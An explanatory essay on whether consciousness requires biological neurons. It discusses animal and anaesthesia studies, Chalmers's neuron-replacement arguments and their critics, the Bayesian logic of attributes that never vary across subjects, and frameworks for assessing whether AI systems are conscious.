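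The measure was a trained report, so the usual doubts about reports apply. The cue separated the neurons' activity from the movement, but the crow could still have decided between "yes" and "no" before the cue appeared. The activity may reflect an unconscious judgement, a conscious perception or both. Someone who accepts a monkey's lever press as evidence of experience would need a reason to reject the crow's answer. The crow's lack of a cortex isn't an acceptable reason if the question is whether consciousness needs one.

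If the crows were conscious, a layered cortex like a mammal's isn't necessary for consciousness. But something in the bird's brain might do the same job. Stacho and colleagues (2020) found that fibres in the forebrains of pigeons and owls form a grid that somewhat resembles the circuits of mammalian cortex. So calling the crow an animal "without a cortex" may exaggerate how much of the relevant attribute is missing.

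In people, the nearest comparison is hydranencephaly, in which a child is born with fluid in place of most of the cortex. *Consciousness without a cerebral cortex* (Merker, 2007) describes such children smiling, laughing and responding to familiar people, and argues that they are conscious. But critics can question whether the children are conscious, since they can't describe their experiences, or whether the cortex is really absent, since some of it usually remains.

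Nematodes differ from people far more than crows do. They are tiny roundworms without a cortex or blood vessels, and the most common laboratory species has 302 neurons. Cockerill (2026) reports in *Your Brain Under Anesthesia Behaves Surprisingly Like a Worm's, Scientists Discover* that Andrea Luppi and colleagues compared neural activity in awake and anaesthetised humans, macaques, marmosets, mice, zebrafish and nematodes. These six kinds of animal span about 700 million years of evolution, and they did not all receive the same drug.

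Under anaesthesia, activity in different parts of the nervous system became less coordinated in every species, and earlier activity predicted later activity less well. Using several drugs and species helps to exclude explanations that apply to only one drug or species. Scans of the mammals measured blood flow, whereas the fish and worms had neurons that lit up when active, so the shared result also can't be an artefact of haemoglobin or blood vessels.

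The anaesthetised animals demonstrably stopped responding to their surroundings. Researchers can infer that a worm also lost consciousness only if they already think it was conscious, and finding the same neural change doesn't establish that it was. Anaesthetics also affect plants and single-celled paramecia, which have no nervous system. A shared response to anaesthetics is therefore weak evidence that a creature was conscious beforehand.

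Changing the species differs from removing one part because it changes many attributes at once. A crow differs from a monkey in the arrangement of its forebrain, but also in its eyes, its body and some 300 million years of separate evolution. These many differences are useful if the crow is conscious, because none of the attributes it lacks can then be strictly necessary. But if a worm is unconscious, nobody could tell which missing attribute explains it, since the worm lacks a cortex, blood, most of the neurons that people have and almost everything else on a typical list of candidates. Attributes that crows, worms and people share, such as living neurons, remain constant in all these comparisons.

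### What has varied in subjects who can report

Almost everyone accepts that awake people who can describe their experiences are conscious. The table separates the attributes researchers have varied in such people from those they have varied only in animals or isolated tissue.

| Attribute | In people who can report | In animals or isolated tissue |
|---|---|---|
| **Varied** | | |
| Connection between the hemispheres | Surgeons have cut it, and patients still report experiences | Also cut in animals |
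| A second connected hemisphere | Children report experiences with one hemisphere disconnected | The disconnected hemisphere shows slow, sleep-like activity |
| **Partly varied** | | |
| Haemoglobin in the blood | Lowered to about a third of normal | Almost entirely replaced in rats, and absent in icefish |
| Electric fields in the cortex | Changed locally by stimulation, which also makes neurons fire | Distorted by metal, mica and cuts in monkeys and cats |
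| **Never removed** | | |
| All layered cortex | At least part of it remains | Absent in crows |
| All connections between the cortex and the brainstem | The cortex that supports the report keeps some of them | Cut in isolated cortex, which cannot report |
| Nuclear spin in the brain | Always present | Always present, although its value in inhaled xenon has varied in mice |
| Living neurons | Always present | Present in every animal here, including nematodes |

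## Can an experiment separate what the brain does from what it is made of?

Every creature that researchers agree is conscious has living neurons that affect one another, the senses and the muscles in an organised way. A machine might one day have the same organisation without any neurons. Philosophers call a pattern of causes and effects a role, and the physical mechanism that carries it out a realiser. Adding two numbers is a role that gears, relays and transistors can all realise. Different mechanisms may or may not be able to realise consciousness too.

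### The missing case

Here, "the role" means whatever organisation an awake brain has and a comatose brain lacks. A system may or may not have this role, and it may or may not have living neurons, so there are four kinds of case.

| What the system has | Example | Conscious? |
|---|---|---|
| The role and living neurons | An awake person | Yes |
| Living neurons without the role | A person in a deep coma | Apparently not |
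| The role without living neurons | A silicon copy of an awake brain | Unknown |
| Neither | A brick | Presumably not |

The gap is in the same place as in the table for visual activity and haemoglobin, but here cases with neither attribute are easy to find. If bricks are unconscious, only two of the four rules from that table remain possible, even without assuming that removing an attribute never creates consciousness. Either consciousness needs only the role, or it needs both the role and living neurons. Researchers would need to observe a subject with the role and no neurons to choose between these rules.

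So nobody has shown that the role is sufficient by itself or that neurons are necessary. Computational functionalists think that the right computation is enough for consciousness, while biological naturalists think that something about living things matters too. Neither side has direct evidence, because both lack a case in which something other than neurons plays the same role.

Neither attribute is easy to define. In *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?*, Campero, Shiller and colleagues (2025) use three levels of description from the neuroscientist David Marr: which outputs a system produces for which inputs, the steps by which it gets from one to the other, and the physical structure that carries out those steps. Two sorting programs can put the same list in order by different steps, so they share a role at the first level but not at the second.

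Few people think that matching inputs and outputs would be enough for consciousness. In a 2026 interview on the podcast Mindscape, Ned Block described an imaginary machine that holds a typed conversation by looking up its replies. Its programmers have stored a sensible reply to everything a person could type during, say, an hour. The machine would be enormous, but it would converse as well as a person, and Block thinks it plainly wouldn't be conscious. The role therefore has to include at least some of what happens between input and output, and part of the dispute is over how much.

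Gamez asks whether a neuron would still be a neuron if it lost its nucleus and gained a chrome skeleton and a resting potential of 100 volts. Biologists recognise neurons partly by finding them in the brains of animals. That works well in a laboratory, but it doesn't help decide whether a synthetic cell in a robot has the attribute that matters for consciousness.

### What a chip would leave unchanged

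The obvious way to produce the missing case is to replace neurons with chips, which is one of Gamez's unnatural experiments.

Briony is the volunteer in Gamez's example. Suppose surgeons replace part of her visual cortex with a chip that responds to every incoming signal exactly as the lost neurons would have. The surrounding neurons receive the same signals as before, so they behave as before, and her speech muscles receive the same commands. When the experimenter shows her a red square, she says she sees a red square.

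We can predict her answer from the chip's specification without assuming anything about her experience. If seeing needs only the role, she gives that answer because she sees the square, but if seeing needs living neurons in that part of her brain, she gives the same answer without seeing it. Her report was good evidence of her experience before the operation, but it can't distinguish between these two rules now because both predict the same words.

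Suppose instead that she says the square has turned grey. Some signal to her speech muscles must then have differed, so the chip didn't do the same job as the neurons. That result would also fit both rules, because the difference in function could have changed her experience whatever the chip was made of.

Briony's own reports can't reveal whether her experience of colour has faded. Noticing such a change involves comparing the colour with a memory, being surprised and thinking that something is wrong. If those processes belong to the role, the chip preserves them, and she will think that everything is normal. Any kind of noticing outside the role cannot affect what she says or does, so an experimenter will never hear about it.

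Researchers could decide to trust people with chips, but all their later findings about consciousness would depend on that decision. Gamez concludes that natural experiments, which use only brains that researchers already trust, cannot test the link between consciousness and biological neurons.

Partial replacements already exist. Cochlear implants do the work of damaged sensory cells in the inner ear, and nobody doubts that their users hear, perhaps because few people thought that hearing took place in those cells. People would have more doubts about a replacement closer to whatever part of the brain matters for experience, which is also where a result would be most informative.

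### Fading and dancing qualia

In *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, Chalmers (1995) tries to fill the gap by argument instead of measurement. He defends the principle that systems with the same fine-grained functional organisation have the same kind of experience, whatever they are made of. A functional organisation consists of components, their possible states, and rules for how each state depends on earlier states and inputs. To count as fine-grained, it must determine everything the system is disposed to do. Chalmers thinks a neuron-by-neuron description of the brain would probably suffice.

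"Qualia" are the felt qualities of experience, such as how red looks. The fading qualia argument has six steps.

1. Suppose that a silicon copy of a conscious person has the same functional organisation but no experience, because it is made of silicon.
2. A series of intermediate systems connects the person to the copy. Each differs from the one before by the replacement of a neuron or two, and all have the same organisation.
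3. Since experience is present at one end of the series and absent at the other, it must either stop abruptly somewhere or fade away.
4. It is very unlikely to stop abruptly.
5. It is very unlikely to fade away.
6. So the supposition is probably false, and the silicon copy is conscious.

To support the fourth step, Chalmers argues that if experience stopped abruptly, replacing a single neuron could eliminate a whole field of experience. An experimenter could then turn that experience on and off by switching between the neuron and its chip. He knows of no other law of nature with a jump like that. Any particular point for the jump, such as when half the neurons have been replaced, would also be arbitrary.

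For the fifth step, Chalmers imagines Joe, who is halfway along the series and watching a basketball game. The original person sees bright red and yellow uniforms, hears a roaring crowd and has a throbbing headache. If experience fades, Joe might see only a tepid pink, hear a distant rumble and feel a slight twinge. But Joe has the same organisation as the original person, so he still praises the bright colours and may complain about the noise. Chalmers finds it hard to believe that Joe could be awake and rational yet wrong about nearly everything he is experiencing.

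The dancing qualia argument deals with the case where the silicon copy is conscious but has different experiences, perhaps seeing blue where the person sees red. If so, two systems somewhere along the series should differ in only a small part of the brain and yet have noticeably different experiences. Chalmers imagines putting both versions of that part in one head, as a neural circuit and a silicon backup, with a switch between them. Flipping the switch back and forth would make a tomato look red, then blue, then red again to the person. Both circuits do the same job, so the person would never remark on the change, or even think that anything had happened. Chalmers concludes that the experience probably doesn't change.

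In 1995 Chalmers considered this the more powerful argument, but according to Mogensen (2025), in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, he now prefers the fading argument. He offers both as plausibility arguments, not proofs, to break a deadlock of intuitions. Block had objected that the population of China could in principle organise itself like a brain, and that it would be bizarre for this to produce a group mind. Chalmers replies that it seems just as bizarre for a hundred billion neurons to produce experience, even though they do.

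### Could Joe be wrong about what he sees?

Chalmers argues against Joe's mistake on the grounds that conscious beings can generally judge their own experiences accurately unless they are distracted or irrational. This is true of every familiar case, but all of those cases involve brains made of neurons. If experience needs neurons and judgement needs only something that plays their role, the two will agree in everybody researchers have ever tested and differ only in someone like Joe. The argument assumes that a regularity people have observed only in brains made of neurons also holds in half-silicon brains.

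The argument still has some force. Anyone who gives up the regularity has to accept that Joe's judgements would stay exactly the same while the experience they are about faded. That would suggest his experience had little to do with his judgements even before the operation. Chalmers is right that this counts against giving up the regularity, but how much it counts depends on views about experience and judgement that the neuron-replacement story doesn't itself support.

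Mogensen discusses a related objection from Block. Chalmers says that Joe has no functional pathology because Joe's brain works just as well as the original person's. But if Joe's experience has faded, his introspective processes are malfunctioning badly, and it seems natural to call that a pathology. Insisting that only a difference in functional organisation could count as a pathology assumes the conclusion.

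The sudden loss of experience may also be less absurd than it sounds. Mogensen notes that some researchers think ordinary experience comes in separate frames with gaps between them. People wouldn't notice the gaps because they would experience nothing during them. The switching on and off that Chalmers finds bizarre might therefore resemble something that already happens, although this doesn't explain why one particular neuron should make the difference.

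Mogensen's own reply is that experience might neither fade nor stop abruptly. Suppose an experience is a pattern of neural activity spread across the whole brain, much as water is H₂O and not just any clear, drinkable liquid. Halfway along the series the pattern is unchanged, but neurons carry only half of it. It may then be indeterminate whether the pattern still counts as neural activity, just as it may be indeterminate whether a man with some hair left is bald. If so, it is also indeterminate whether Joe has the original vivid experience. He definitely has no other, so he isn't seeing a faded pink while calling it bright red. There are also no two neighbours in the series where one definitely has the experience and the next definitely doesn't.

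This reply depends on two assumptions that Mogensen admits are controversial. The first is that an experience corresponds to a single overall pattern of neural activity, as in theories like the global neuronal workspace. If separate patches of activity each contributed part of the experience, replacing them one after another might remove it part by part, so it would fade after all. The second is that it can be indeterminate whether there is anything it is like to be Joe. Many people find this harder to accept than indeterminacy about whether someone is bald. But Chalmers needs to rule this possibility out, and his list of possibilities was incomplete without it.

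Another objection is that the series might be impossible to build. Rosa Cao and Peter Godfrey-Smith have questioned whether anything other than living cells could do everything neurons do. Besides signals from other neurons, a neuron responds to hormones, to gases that diffuse through the tissue and to nearby electric fields, and it changes its own structure. Chalmers allows for part of this, since he would count glia as components and replace them too if they turned out to matter. But every detail he adds to what a replacement must do leaves fewer materials that could do it, and in the end only a real neuron might behave exactly as required.

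As Mogensen points out, this wouldn't refute Chalmers's principle, which is the conditional claim that if a silicon copy with the same organisation can exist, it has the same experiences. The same condition limits what the principle implies about present AI systems, because a language model isn't a neuron-by-neuron copy of anyone's brain. Someone fully convinced by the fading qualia argument would still need a separate argument that a system with a very different organisation is conscious.

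### Block's comb jellies

According to *Does consciousness require biology?*, a commentary on Block's *Can Only Meat Machines Be Conscious?* (2025), Block thinks that many theories of consciousness are "meat neutral". In his view, they identify a computational role that goes with consciousness in people and treat that role as enough, neglecting the possibility that consciousness depends on the biological processes beneath the computation. Treating the role as enough follows the same reasoning as the parsimonious solution in qualitative comparative analysis, with neurons in place of haemoglobin.

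Block said on Mindscape that the mechanism might count, not the substance, so he isn't claiming that carbon is special. Neurons work by moving ions across a membrane, and he can imagine something similar built from other ions or other materials. The interviewer, the physicist Sean Carroll, said that an abacus and an electronic computer can add the same numbers by different processes. Block agreed with him that this difference might matter, but that whether the abacus is made of iron or wood would not.

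One mechanism Block suggests is the combination of electrical and chemical signalling. In most animals, a signal travels along a neuron electrically, crosses to the next neuron as a chemical, and becomes electrical again. He finds it striking that evolution settled on this roundabout arrangement, and offers as a clue comb jellies, transparent sea animals that look somewhat like jellyfish. In at least one stage of life, part of their nervous system seems to be almost purely electrical, with chemical connections only where it meets the sense organs and the cells that produce movement. He calls their lineage an evolutionary dead end because the more complex animals, including people, all came from the branch that combined electrical and chemical signals.

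The evidence is thin, and Block describes the proposal as speculation. He notes that biologists disagree about whether comb jellies or sponges were the first animals to branch off, and that scientific understanding was still changing. Comb jellies have also survived for hundreds of millions of years, which makes it odd to call them a dead end. They differ from other animals in many ways, so their simplicity might have nothing to do with how their neurons communicate. Most importantly, the comparison concerns complexity. If chemical signals helped animals to evolve complicated nervous systems, they may have done so by enabling better computation, for example by supporting learning. A functionalist could accept that explanation. The comb jellies would support Block's suggestion only if we could tell that a creature with the same abilities and no chemical signalling lacked experience.

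The line between role and realiser is also hard to draw. *Does consciousness require biology?* raises the objection that any realiser has a role of its own at a lower level. For example, releasing a chemical realises the role of passing on a signal, but the release is itself a pattern of causes and effects among smaller parts. The dispute may then be about how far down the important organisation goes. Block answers that anyone who keeps going to lower levels must eventually reach something that isn't computation, unless the universe is computation all the way down.

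Where people draw this line affects what they consider a good candidate for consciousness. An insect's cells have a lot in common with ours, including electrochemical signalling, but an insect cannot hold a conversation or plan a holiday. A large language model can do both, but its hardware works nothing like a neuron. Block notes that theories based on computation tend to favour AI systems over simple animals, while theories based on the underlying biology tend to do the reverse. Insects also compute in sophisticated ways, so the contrast is one of degree. He told *Mindscape* that we can only extrapolate from ourselves, and we don't know whether to go by our computational properties or by those underneath. He gives each a probability of 50%.

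### Life as a requirement

The neuroscientist Anil Seth goes further in connecting consciousness with biology. His *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025) sets out several versions of the view that consciousness depends on being alive. On Seth's account, the brain constantly predicts the state of the body to keep it within the narrow limits that life requires, and emotions and the sense of being a self grow out of this regulation. The regulation extends to the metabolism of single cells, which constantly rebuild their own parts. A program can move from one computer to another without changing, but a living brain may have no clean division between what it does and what it is.

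Block says Seth thinks the stuff itself is important. That seems a little too strong, since Seth accepts that life need not be based on carbon and says he isn't relying on a mysterious vital force. *Peirce's revenge on the Chinese Room* calls Seth's position "substrate flexibility", an intermediate view between functionalism and a strict dependence on biology.

A living body is at least as constant an attribute as neurons. Every subject who has reported an experience was alive, needed energy and maintained their own cells. This evidence fits Seth's view, but it would look the same if life were only the way conscious systems have arisen so far. Klatzmann and Doerig (2026), in *What biology can, and cannot, tell us about conscious AI*, point out that all the conscious systems we know of also live on Earth, but nobody concludes from this that consciousness requires the Earth.

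In *In Search of A Biological Crux for AI Consciousness*, Saad proposes a useful filter for evidence that connects consciousness with biology: ask whether it bears on the claim that consciousness requires biology. Much of it does not. For example, anaesthetics act on neurons and abolish consciousness, but a functionalist expects that too, because interfering with the neurons in a brain interferes with the role they carry out. One critic, who already doubted computational functionalism before reading Seth's article, writes in *On Anil Seth's "Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism"* that the article slightly lowered their confidence in biological naturalism. They reasoned that Seth would probably have used stronger arguments for the view if neuroscientists had them.

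### Requirements that no test could detect

Klatzmann and Doerig distinguish two versions of biological naturalism, which differ on whether biology affects how a system processes information. In the first, it doesn't, and a machine could in principle reproduce all of the brain's information processing but still wouldn't be conscious. In the second, living things can process information in ways that machines cannot, and consciousness depends on that processing.

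Klatzmann and Doerig argue that nobody could ever test the version of the claim on which biology makes no difference to processing. All measures of consciousness ultimately rest on reports or other behaviour, and a machine with the same processing would behave in the same way. Their example is a patient who, like Briony, has a chip that does the work of lost brain tissue. The patient passes every test and insists on being conscious. Anyone who says that the patient's experience has gone or changed has no observation to support this. Klatzmann and Doerig grant that the claim might be true but call it scientifically inert.

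Klatzmann and Doerig think real cases are approaching, and cite a blind person who reported seeing simple patterns after surgeons put electrodes into the person's visual cortex. They suggest that someone who holds this version of biological naturalism would always have to doubt such reports. This example is weaker than the imaginary one, because the electrodes only stimulate the cortex, which still consists of living neurons. A biological naturalist can therefore accept the report, but will face a difficulty when a device takes over the work of the cortex itself.

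The argument about untestable claims applies to both sides. If no observation could show that the patient with the chip has lost consciousness, none could show that the patient has kept it. The claim that the role is enough, whatever realises it, is as untestable as the claim that biology is also needed, because the two disagree only about systems that behave identically. Klatzmann and Doerig conclude at one point that what matters is what biology does and not what it is made of, but their premises support only the weaker conclusion that experiments can investigate what biology does. A functionalist may have other reasons, such as parsimony, to prefer the claim that the role is enough, but the reports of people with chips don't favour either claim.

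The version in which biology does affect processing is easier to investigate. Klatzmann and Doerig say that its supporters have to show both that machines cannot have the biological feature they propose and that the feature matters for consciousness. Many proposals establish at most one of these. For instance, experiments have linked consciousness to how neurons combine signals in their branches, but nobody has shown that a machine couldn't do this in a similar way.

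Unlike a digital computer, the brain is continuous. Neurons can fire at any moment and their membrane voltages can take any value, while a computer stores every number with limited precision. The brain is also chaotic, meaning that tiny differences grow over time, so rounding errors would soon make a digital model of a brain diverge from the original. Klatzmann and Doerig compare this to the weather, which is also chaotic. A computer model cannot predict whether it will rain on a certain day next year, but it can reproduce the typical behaviour of the atmosphere, including how hurricanes form and how fast they move. Someone who thinks that continuity matters for consciousness has to explain why consciousness depends on the brain's exact sequence of states and not on its typical behaviour.

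(The comparison is about prediction. Whether a computer that models the brain would have experiences, or would be like a model of a hurricane that leaves everything dry, is a separate dispute. Block thinks that a machine can carry out the computations involved in freezing without anything in it freezing, and that nobody knows whether consciousness is like that.)

Suppose a drug stops neurons from combining signals in their branches, and people who take it lose consciousness. This removal experiment would show at most that such processing is necessary in brains like theirs. It would leave open whether an artificial part could do the same processing. If engineers built such a part, researchers would face the same problem as with Briony's chip. If they proved that no machine could ever do this processing, then a machine with the full role could not exist, and the missing case could never be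 observed. It would then hardly matter which rule is true, because both would imply that no machine is conscious. Klatzmann and Doerig similarly note that functionalism and this version of biological naturalism are compatible. Both are true if consciousness is information processing that only living things can carry out.

*The case for neurons* gives a more abstract argument that chips can't be conscious. Engineers design processors so that small physical irregularities don't change the result of a computation. The computation therefore determines what an AI system does, regardless of what happens in the hardware below that level. If consciousness affects how a system's states develop in ways the computation doesn't determine, it can't do so on a chip, and the chip isn't conscious. The reasoning about chips seems sound, but the conclusion depends on the premise that consciousness has such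 an effect. A functionalist would reject that premise, because functionalists think consciousness affects behaviour through the computation and not in addition to it. Like the fading qualia argument, this one uses an assumption in place of the missing measurement, and the other side has no reason to accept it.

### How assessments of AI systems deal with the gap

People who assess AI systems for consciousness must do so before the dispute is settled. According to Eric Schwitzgebel's *AI and Consciousness*, 25% of 582 AI researchers in a 2024 survey expected conscious AI within ten years, and 70% expected it by 2100. Seth, Block and others think conscious AI is a distant prospect, if it is possible at all.

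Asking the systems is not much help, because language models learn from text in which people describe their own experiences. A model that outputs "I feel lonely" may only be continuing a familiar pattern. Block told Mindscape that the most promising test he knows of would be to train a model on text that contains nothing written from a first-person point of view. If the model developed such a point of view anyway, that would be far more convincing than any evidence available now, because imitation could no longer explain the model's output. The constant would remain, though, since researchers would still have learned to interpret first-person reports from people with neurons. A system with the role but no experience might produce the same words as Briony with her chip, and for the same reasons.

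One approach is to assume that the right computation is enough for consciousness. In 2023 Patrick Butlin and colleagues adopted this view, called computational functionalism, as a working hypothesis. They drew up a list of indicators from leading scientific theories of consciousness, such as whether a system broadcasts information widely among its parts, and checked AI systems against it. They concluded that, if the hypothesis is true, people could realistically build conscious AI systems in the near term. The result is useful to anyone who accepts the hypothesis, but it can't count as evidence for it, because a system could satisfy every indicator and still lack the brain's material, which may also be necessary.

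Campero and colleagues classify 14 objections to digital consciousness by Marr's levels and by strength. Some objections imply only that consciousness depends on something besides computation, which a digital machine might happen to have. Others imply that the right structure would be very hard or impossible to build in a digital machine. People often confuse doubts about functionalism with doubts about digital consciousness. A functionalist could deny that any digital computer will be conscious by arguing that the computation has to be analogue, as it partly is in the brain. Someone who rejects functionalism could still think that certain computers are conscious because of how their hardware is arranged. Campero and colleagues disagree among themselves about the objections, and they recommend dividing one's confidence among them. If any confidence is left over, the possibility of digital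 consciousness deserves attention.

Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026), in *From cacophony to hierarchy*, turn this advice into a calculation. Seth is one of the team, along with several researchers at Google DeepMind. They distinguish five levels at which the organisation that matters for consciousness might lie: outward behaviour, computation, the system's internal causal structure, the workings of a living organism, and the organism's dealings with its environment. An assessor decides how likely each level is to be the critical one, and how well a system does at each. In simplified form, the overall credence is a weighted average,

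P(conscious) = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃ + w₄p₄ + w₅p₅,

where w is the credence that a level is the critical one, p is the probability that the system has what consciousness requires at that level, and the five weights add up to one.

As an example with invented figures and only two levels, suppose an assessor thinks a language model has a 0.7 probability of meeting the requirements at the level of computation and a 0.01 probability at the level of the organism. If the assessor puts 80% of the weight on computation and 20% on the organism, the overall credence is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.01, or about 0.56. If the weights are swapped, it falls to about 0.15, even though the evidence about the model is the same.

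Chandaria and colleagues find the same sensitivity in their full version. Their illustrative assessments of current language models range from below 0.01 to about 0.8, depending on how the assessor reads the evidence and divides their credence among theories. They warn against treating this as an established range for the probability that the models are conscious. The method helps two people with different answers see whether they disagree about the system or about which level matters. But the weights have to come from outside the method, and no experiment has yet measured them.

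The framework also assumes that experience depends on a system's organisation at some level of detail, and it treats theories about special materials as claims about which materials can have that organisation. This fits the view that only living cells can do what the brain does, but it seems to fit less well with the claim that two systems could have exactly the same organisation and still differ in consciousness because of what they are made of.

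Chandaria and colleagues tested the model on a human and a thermostat, and it gave sensible results for both, as any reasonable method should. But a human has both the role and living neurons, and a thermostat has neither, so a method that wrongly treated the role as sufficient would also pass.

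## Does the argument rule out too much?

The Sun has been nearby in every experiment on consciousness, so it is a background attribute, just as haemoglobin and living neurons are. If experimenters can't call some brain activity sufficient for consciousness because every volunteer had haemoglobin, then the Sun's presence seems to be an equal obstacle, yet nobody worries about it. The same problem arises in other sciences. Chemists say that copper conducts electricity, although they have tested only a tiny fraction of the world's copper, all of it in one galaxy. If the argument about constants means they can't say so, something must be wrong with it.

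### Bread, eggs and emeralds

The argument may seem to be only the problem of induction, which every science faces. David Hume set out that problem in *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748). Bread had always nourished Hume, but he could suppose without contradiction that the next loaf would not. Nobody can argue from experience that the future will resemble the past, because every argument from experience depends on that assumption. Hume concluded that custom leads people to expect bread to nourish them.

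Hume's doubt applies even to a volunteer who is exactly like the last thousand. The argument about constants is much less sceptical, because it applies only to a subject who differs from all the earlier ones in a specific way, such as having no haemoglobin. Someone who makes this argument can accept that the next volunteer with haemoglobin will be conscious if the activity occurs. A neuroscientist can therefore ignore Hume's problem, as chemists do, and still face this one.

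Hume wrote that "from causes which appear similar we expect similar effects," but he also remarked that nobody expects all eggs to taste the same just because they look alike. To generalise well, people have to know which similarities matter.

Nelson Goodman made this problem precise in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). He invented the word "grue", which applies to things examined before a certain time if they are green, and to all other things if they are blue. Every emerald examined before that time is both green and grue. The evidence therefore fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, although the second implies that emeralds first examined later will be blue. "Regularities are where you find them, and you can find them anywhere," Goodman wrote. Only some regularities support predictions. Finding that one piece of copper conducts electricity is a reason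 to expect the next piece to conduct it, but finding that one man in a room is a third son is no reason to expect the next man to be one.

Goodman solved this by preferring terms with a better track record. People have made many successful predictions with "green" and none with "grue". This helps rule out the Sun as a condition, since "only near the Sun" has hardly ever been a useful addition to a law about brains, but it doesn't help rule out haemoglobin, because "only with a supply of blood" has an excellent record in biology. "The activity brings consciousness only in a creature with haemoglobin" has the same form as the ordinary truth that a struck match lights only in oxygen, and is nothing like the grue rule.

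The objection is right that scientists routinely leave unchanging attributes out of their laws, and are often justified in doing so. But the justification has to come from something other than the experiments in which the attribute stayed constant, and scientists may have much better grounds for leaving out the Sun than for leaving out living neurons.

### A thousand trials with haemoglobin and one without

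Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, separates what an experiment contributes from what the researcher believed beforehand. Let A be the activity and B the constant. For the hypotheses "A suffices" and "A and B are both needed", the rule is

new odds = old odds × P(result if A suffices) / P(result if A and B are both needed).

When B is present, both hypotheses predict that the subject will be conscious with A and unconscious without it. The fraction is therefore exactly one. A thousand such trials multiply the odds by one a thousand times, so a researcher who began at even odds is still at even odds. (The trials do count heavily against the idea that A is irrelevant.)

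Suppose someone manages to run a single trial with A but without B, using a measure of consciousness that is right 95% of the time. If A suffices, the subject is conscious and the measure reads "conscious" with probability 0.95. If B is also needed, the subject is unconscious and the measure reads "conscious" by mistake, with probability 0.05. The ratio of these probabilities is 19, so one "conscious" reading multiplies the odds that A suffices by 19. A researcher who began at even odds is now 95% sure that A suffices, while one who began at 100 to 1 against is now at about 5 to 1 against.

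That calculation assumes that the measure still works without B, although researchers can only have established the 95% figure in subjects who have B. If there is a 10% chance that the measure breaks down in a subject without B and always gives the reading "conscious", that reading shifts the odds by about 6.6 to 1 instead of 19 to 1. Repeating the trial hardly helps, because a broken measure would also produce an unbroken run of "conscious" readings. Even a very long run can't shift the odds by more than 10 to 1.

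If the measure is certain to break down in this way, both hypotheses predict the same reading, so the reading doesn't change their odds. Briony's chip is an example, since her words follow from the chip's specification whether or not seeing needs neurons.

Geyer's bloodless rats are a better case. If losing haemoglobin abolished consciousness the way fainting does, the rats should have collapsed, but they didn't. The sceptic's reply that they were unconscious but kept moving was unlikely to begin with, because the familiar ways of losing consciousness have obvious effects on behaviour.

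### Where the starting odds come from

When every available trial includes B, any conclusion about whether B is necessary depends entirely on the prior odds. Researchers have four main ways of setting those odds, which work much better for some constant attributes than for others.

There is a respectable argument for preferring the simpler hypothesis "A" to "A and B". Volunteers have a great many things in common, such as living on a planet with one large moon and being born after the Bronze Age. Consider all the hypotheses of the form "A and this one constant are needed, and nothing else". At most one of them can be true, so their probabilities can't add up to more than one. If there are a million of them, their average probability is at most one in a million. A researcher can therefore dismiss most constants without examining them, including the Sun, unless there is a specific reason to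 think it matters.

If 100 constants each have an independent 2% chance of being needed for consciousness, the chance that at least one is needed is about 87%. It may be reasonable to dismiss any particular constant, but calling A sufficient by itself means dismissing all of them at once.

Simplicity also depends on what people treat as basic. To a philosopher, "the role" may look simpler than "the role, carried out by living neurons". A biologist may say that working neurons are simple and familiar, and that the role is an abstraction from them. So simplicity is enough to reject the claim that consciousness requires the Sun, counts slightly against the claim that it requires haemoglobin, and does very little to settle whether it requires neurons.

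A known mechanism is usually more helpful. The Sun can affect a brain through light, heat, gravity and particles. People are conscious at night and at the bottom of mines, and a heater can replace the Sun's warmth. The Earth falls freely around the Sun, so nobody feels the Sun's pull apart from weak tides. The solar particles that pass through the Earth at night hardly interact with anything. So the Sun seems to matter to consciousness only by keeping people alive.

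Neurons need oxygen and haemoglobin delivers it, which at first makes it more likely that haemoglobin, the constant here, matters. But the same mechanism implies that any other way of delivering enough oxygen should work, and Weiskopf's anaemic volunteers did recover their speed when they breathed extra oxygen. Biologists also know in great detail how neurons produce speech and movement, but they have no comparable account of how neurons produce experience. They therefore can't tell whether a substitute for neurons that produced the right speech and movement would also produce experience.

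Researchers can also ask whether attributes similar to B have turned out not to matter. Being near the Sun is a fact about location, and studies of consciousness give much the same results in Milan and Moscow. Haemoglobin is part of the body's supply system, and people stay conscious while machines do the work of their hearts, lungs or kidneys. It is unclear what neurons should be compared to. If they are like the heart, anything that does the same job would suffice. But Negro and Mudrik point out in *Extrapolating other consciousnesses* that many biological explanations hold only for some kinds of creature. For example, an account of how people digest food does not apply to cows, and an account of human consciousness may be similarly limited.

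Finally, B may vary a little even if nobody can remove it. The Earth is about 3% further from the Sun in July than in January, and people are equally conscious in both months, but this evidence is too weak to be why anyone dismisses the Sun. Haemoglobin has varied far more, down to about a third of normal in volunteers and almost to nothing in rats. The rats matter because a trend may not continue beyond the range tested. Water changes very little as it cools from 20 degrees to 1 degree, and then it freezes. For neurons, there is hardly any trend to extrapolate from. People lose neurons through age, injury and surgery, but the part of the role those neurons played is lost too. Cochlear implants do replace living cells, but only at the edge of the nervous system.

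The Sun looks irrelevant on almost every ground, and haemoglobin looks replaceable. None of the four grounds settles whether living neurons are necessary. The argument about constants therefore doesn't rule out ordinary science, because scientists can still generalise when they have other evidence, as they usually do. Copper is an easy case because people can measure its conductivity almost anywhere, and the wiring of the Voyager 1 spacecraft still works more than 20 billion kilometres from the Sun. Nobody can check for consciousness in the same way, so some researchers are trying to develop measures that would work in more kinds of subject.

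### From hot hands to thermometers

People could once measure temperature only by touch. Mckilliam's *Explanation, Understanding, and the Methodological Problem in Consciousness Science* (2025) describes how they found a better method. Experimenters noticed that the hotter something felt, the more it made a fluid expand. The best explanation was that a single property, temperature, caused both the feeling and the expansion. They could then use the fluid where touch was useless, as with boiling water, and correct their sense of touch when the two disagreed. The historian Hasok Chang calls this process "epistemic iteration", because each stage builds on and corrects the one before, without needing secure foundations.

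The natural-kind method applies the same idea to consciousness. A natural kind is a category that reflects how the world is organised, not just how people group things. Gold is the standard example. Its atomic number, 79, explains why its colour and softness go together, so someone who has studied a few pieces of gold can predict what others will be like. The same is true of Goodman's copper but not of his third sons. If consciousness is a natural kind, researchers may be able to generalise about it in the same way.

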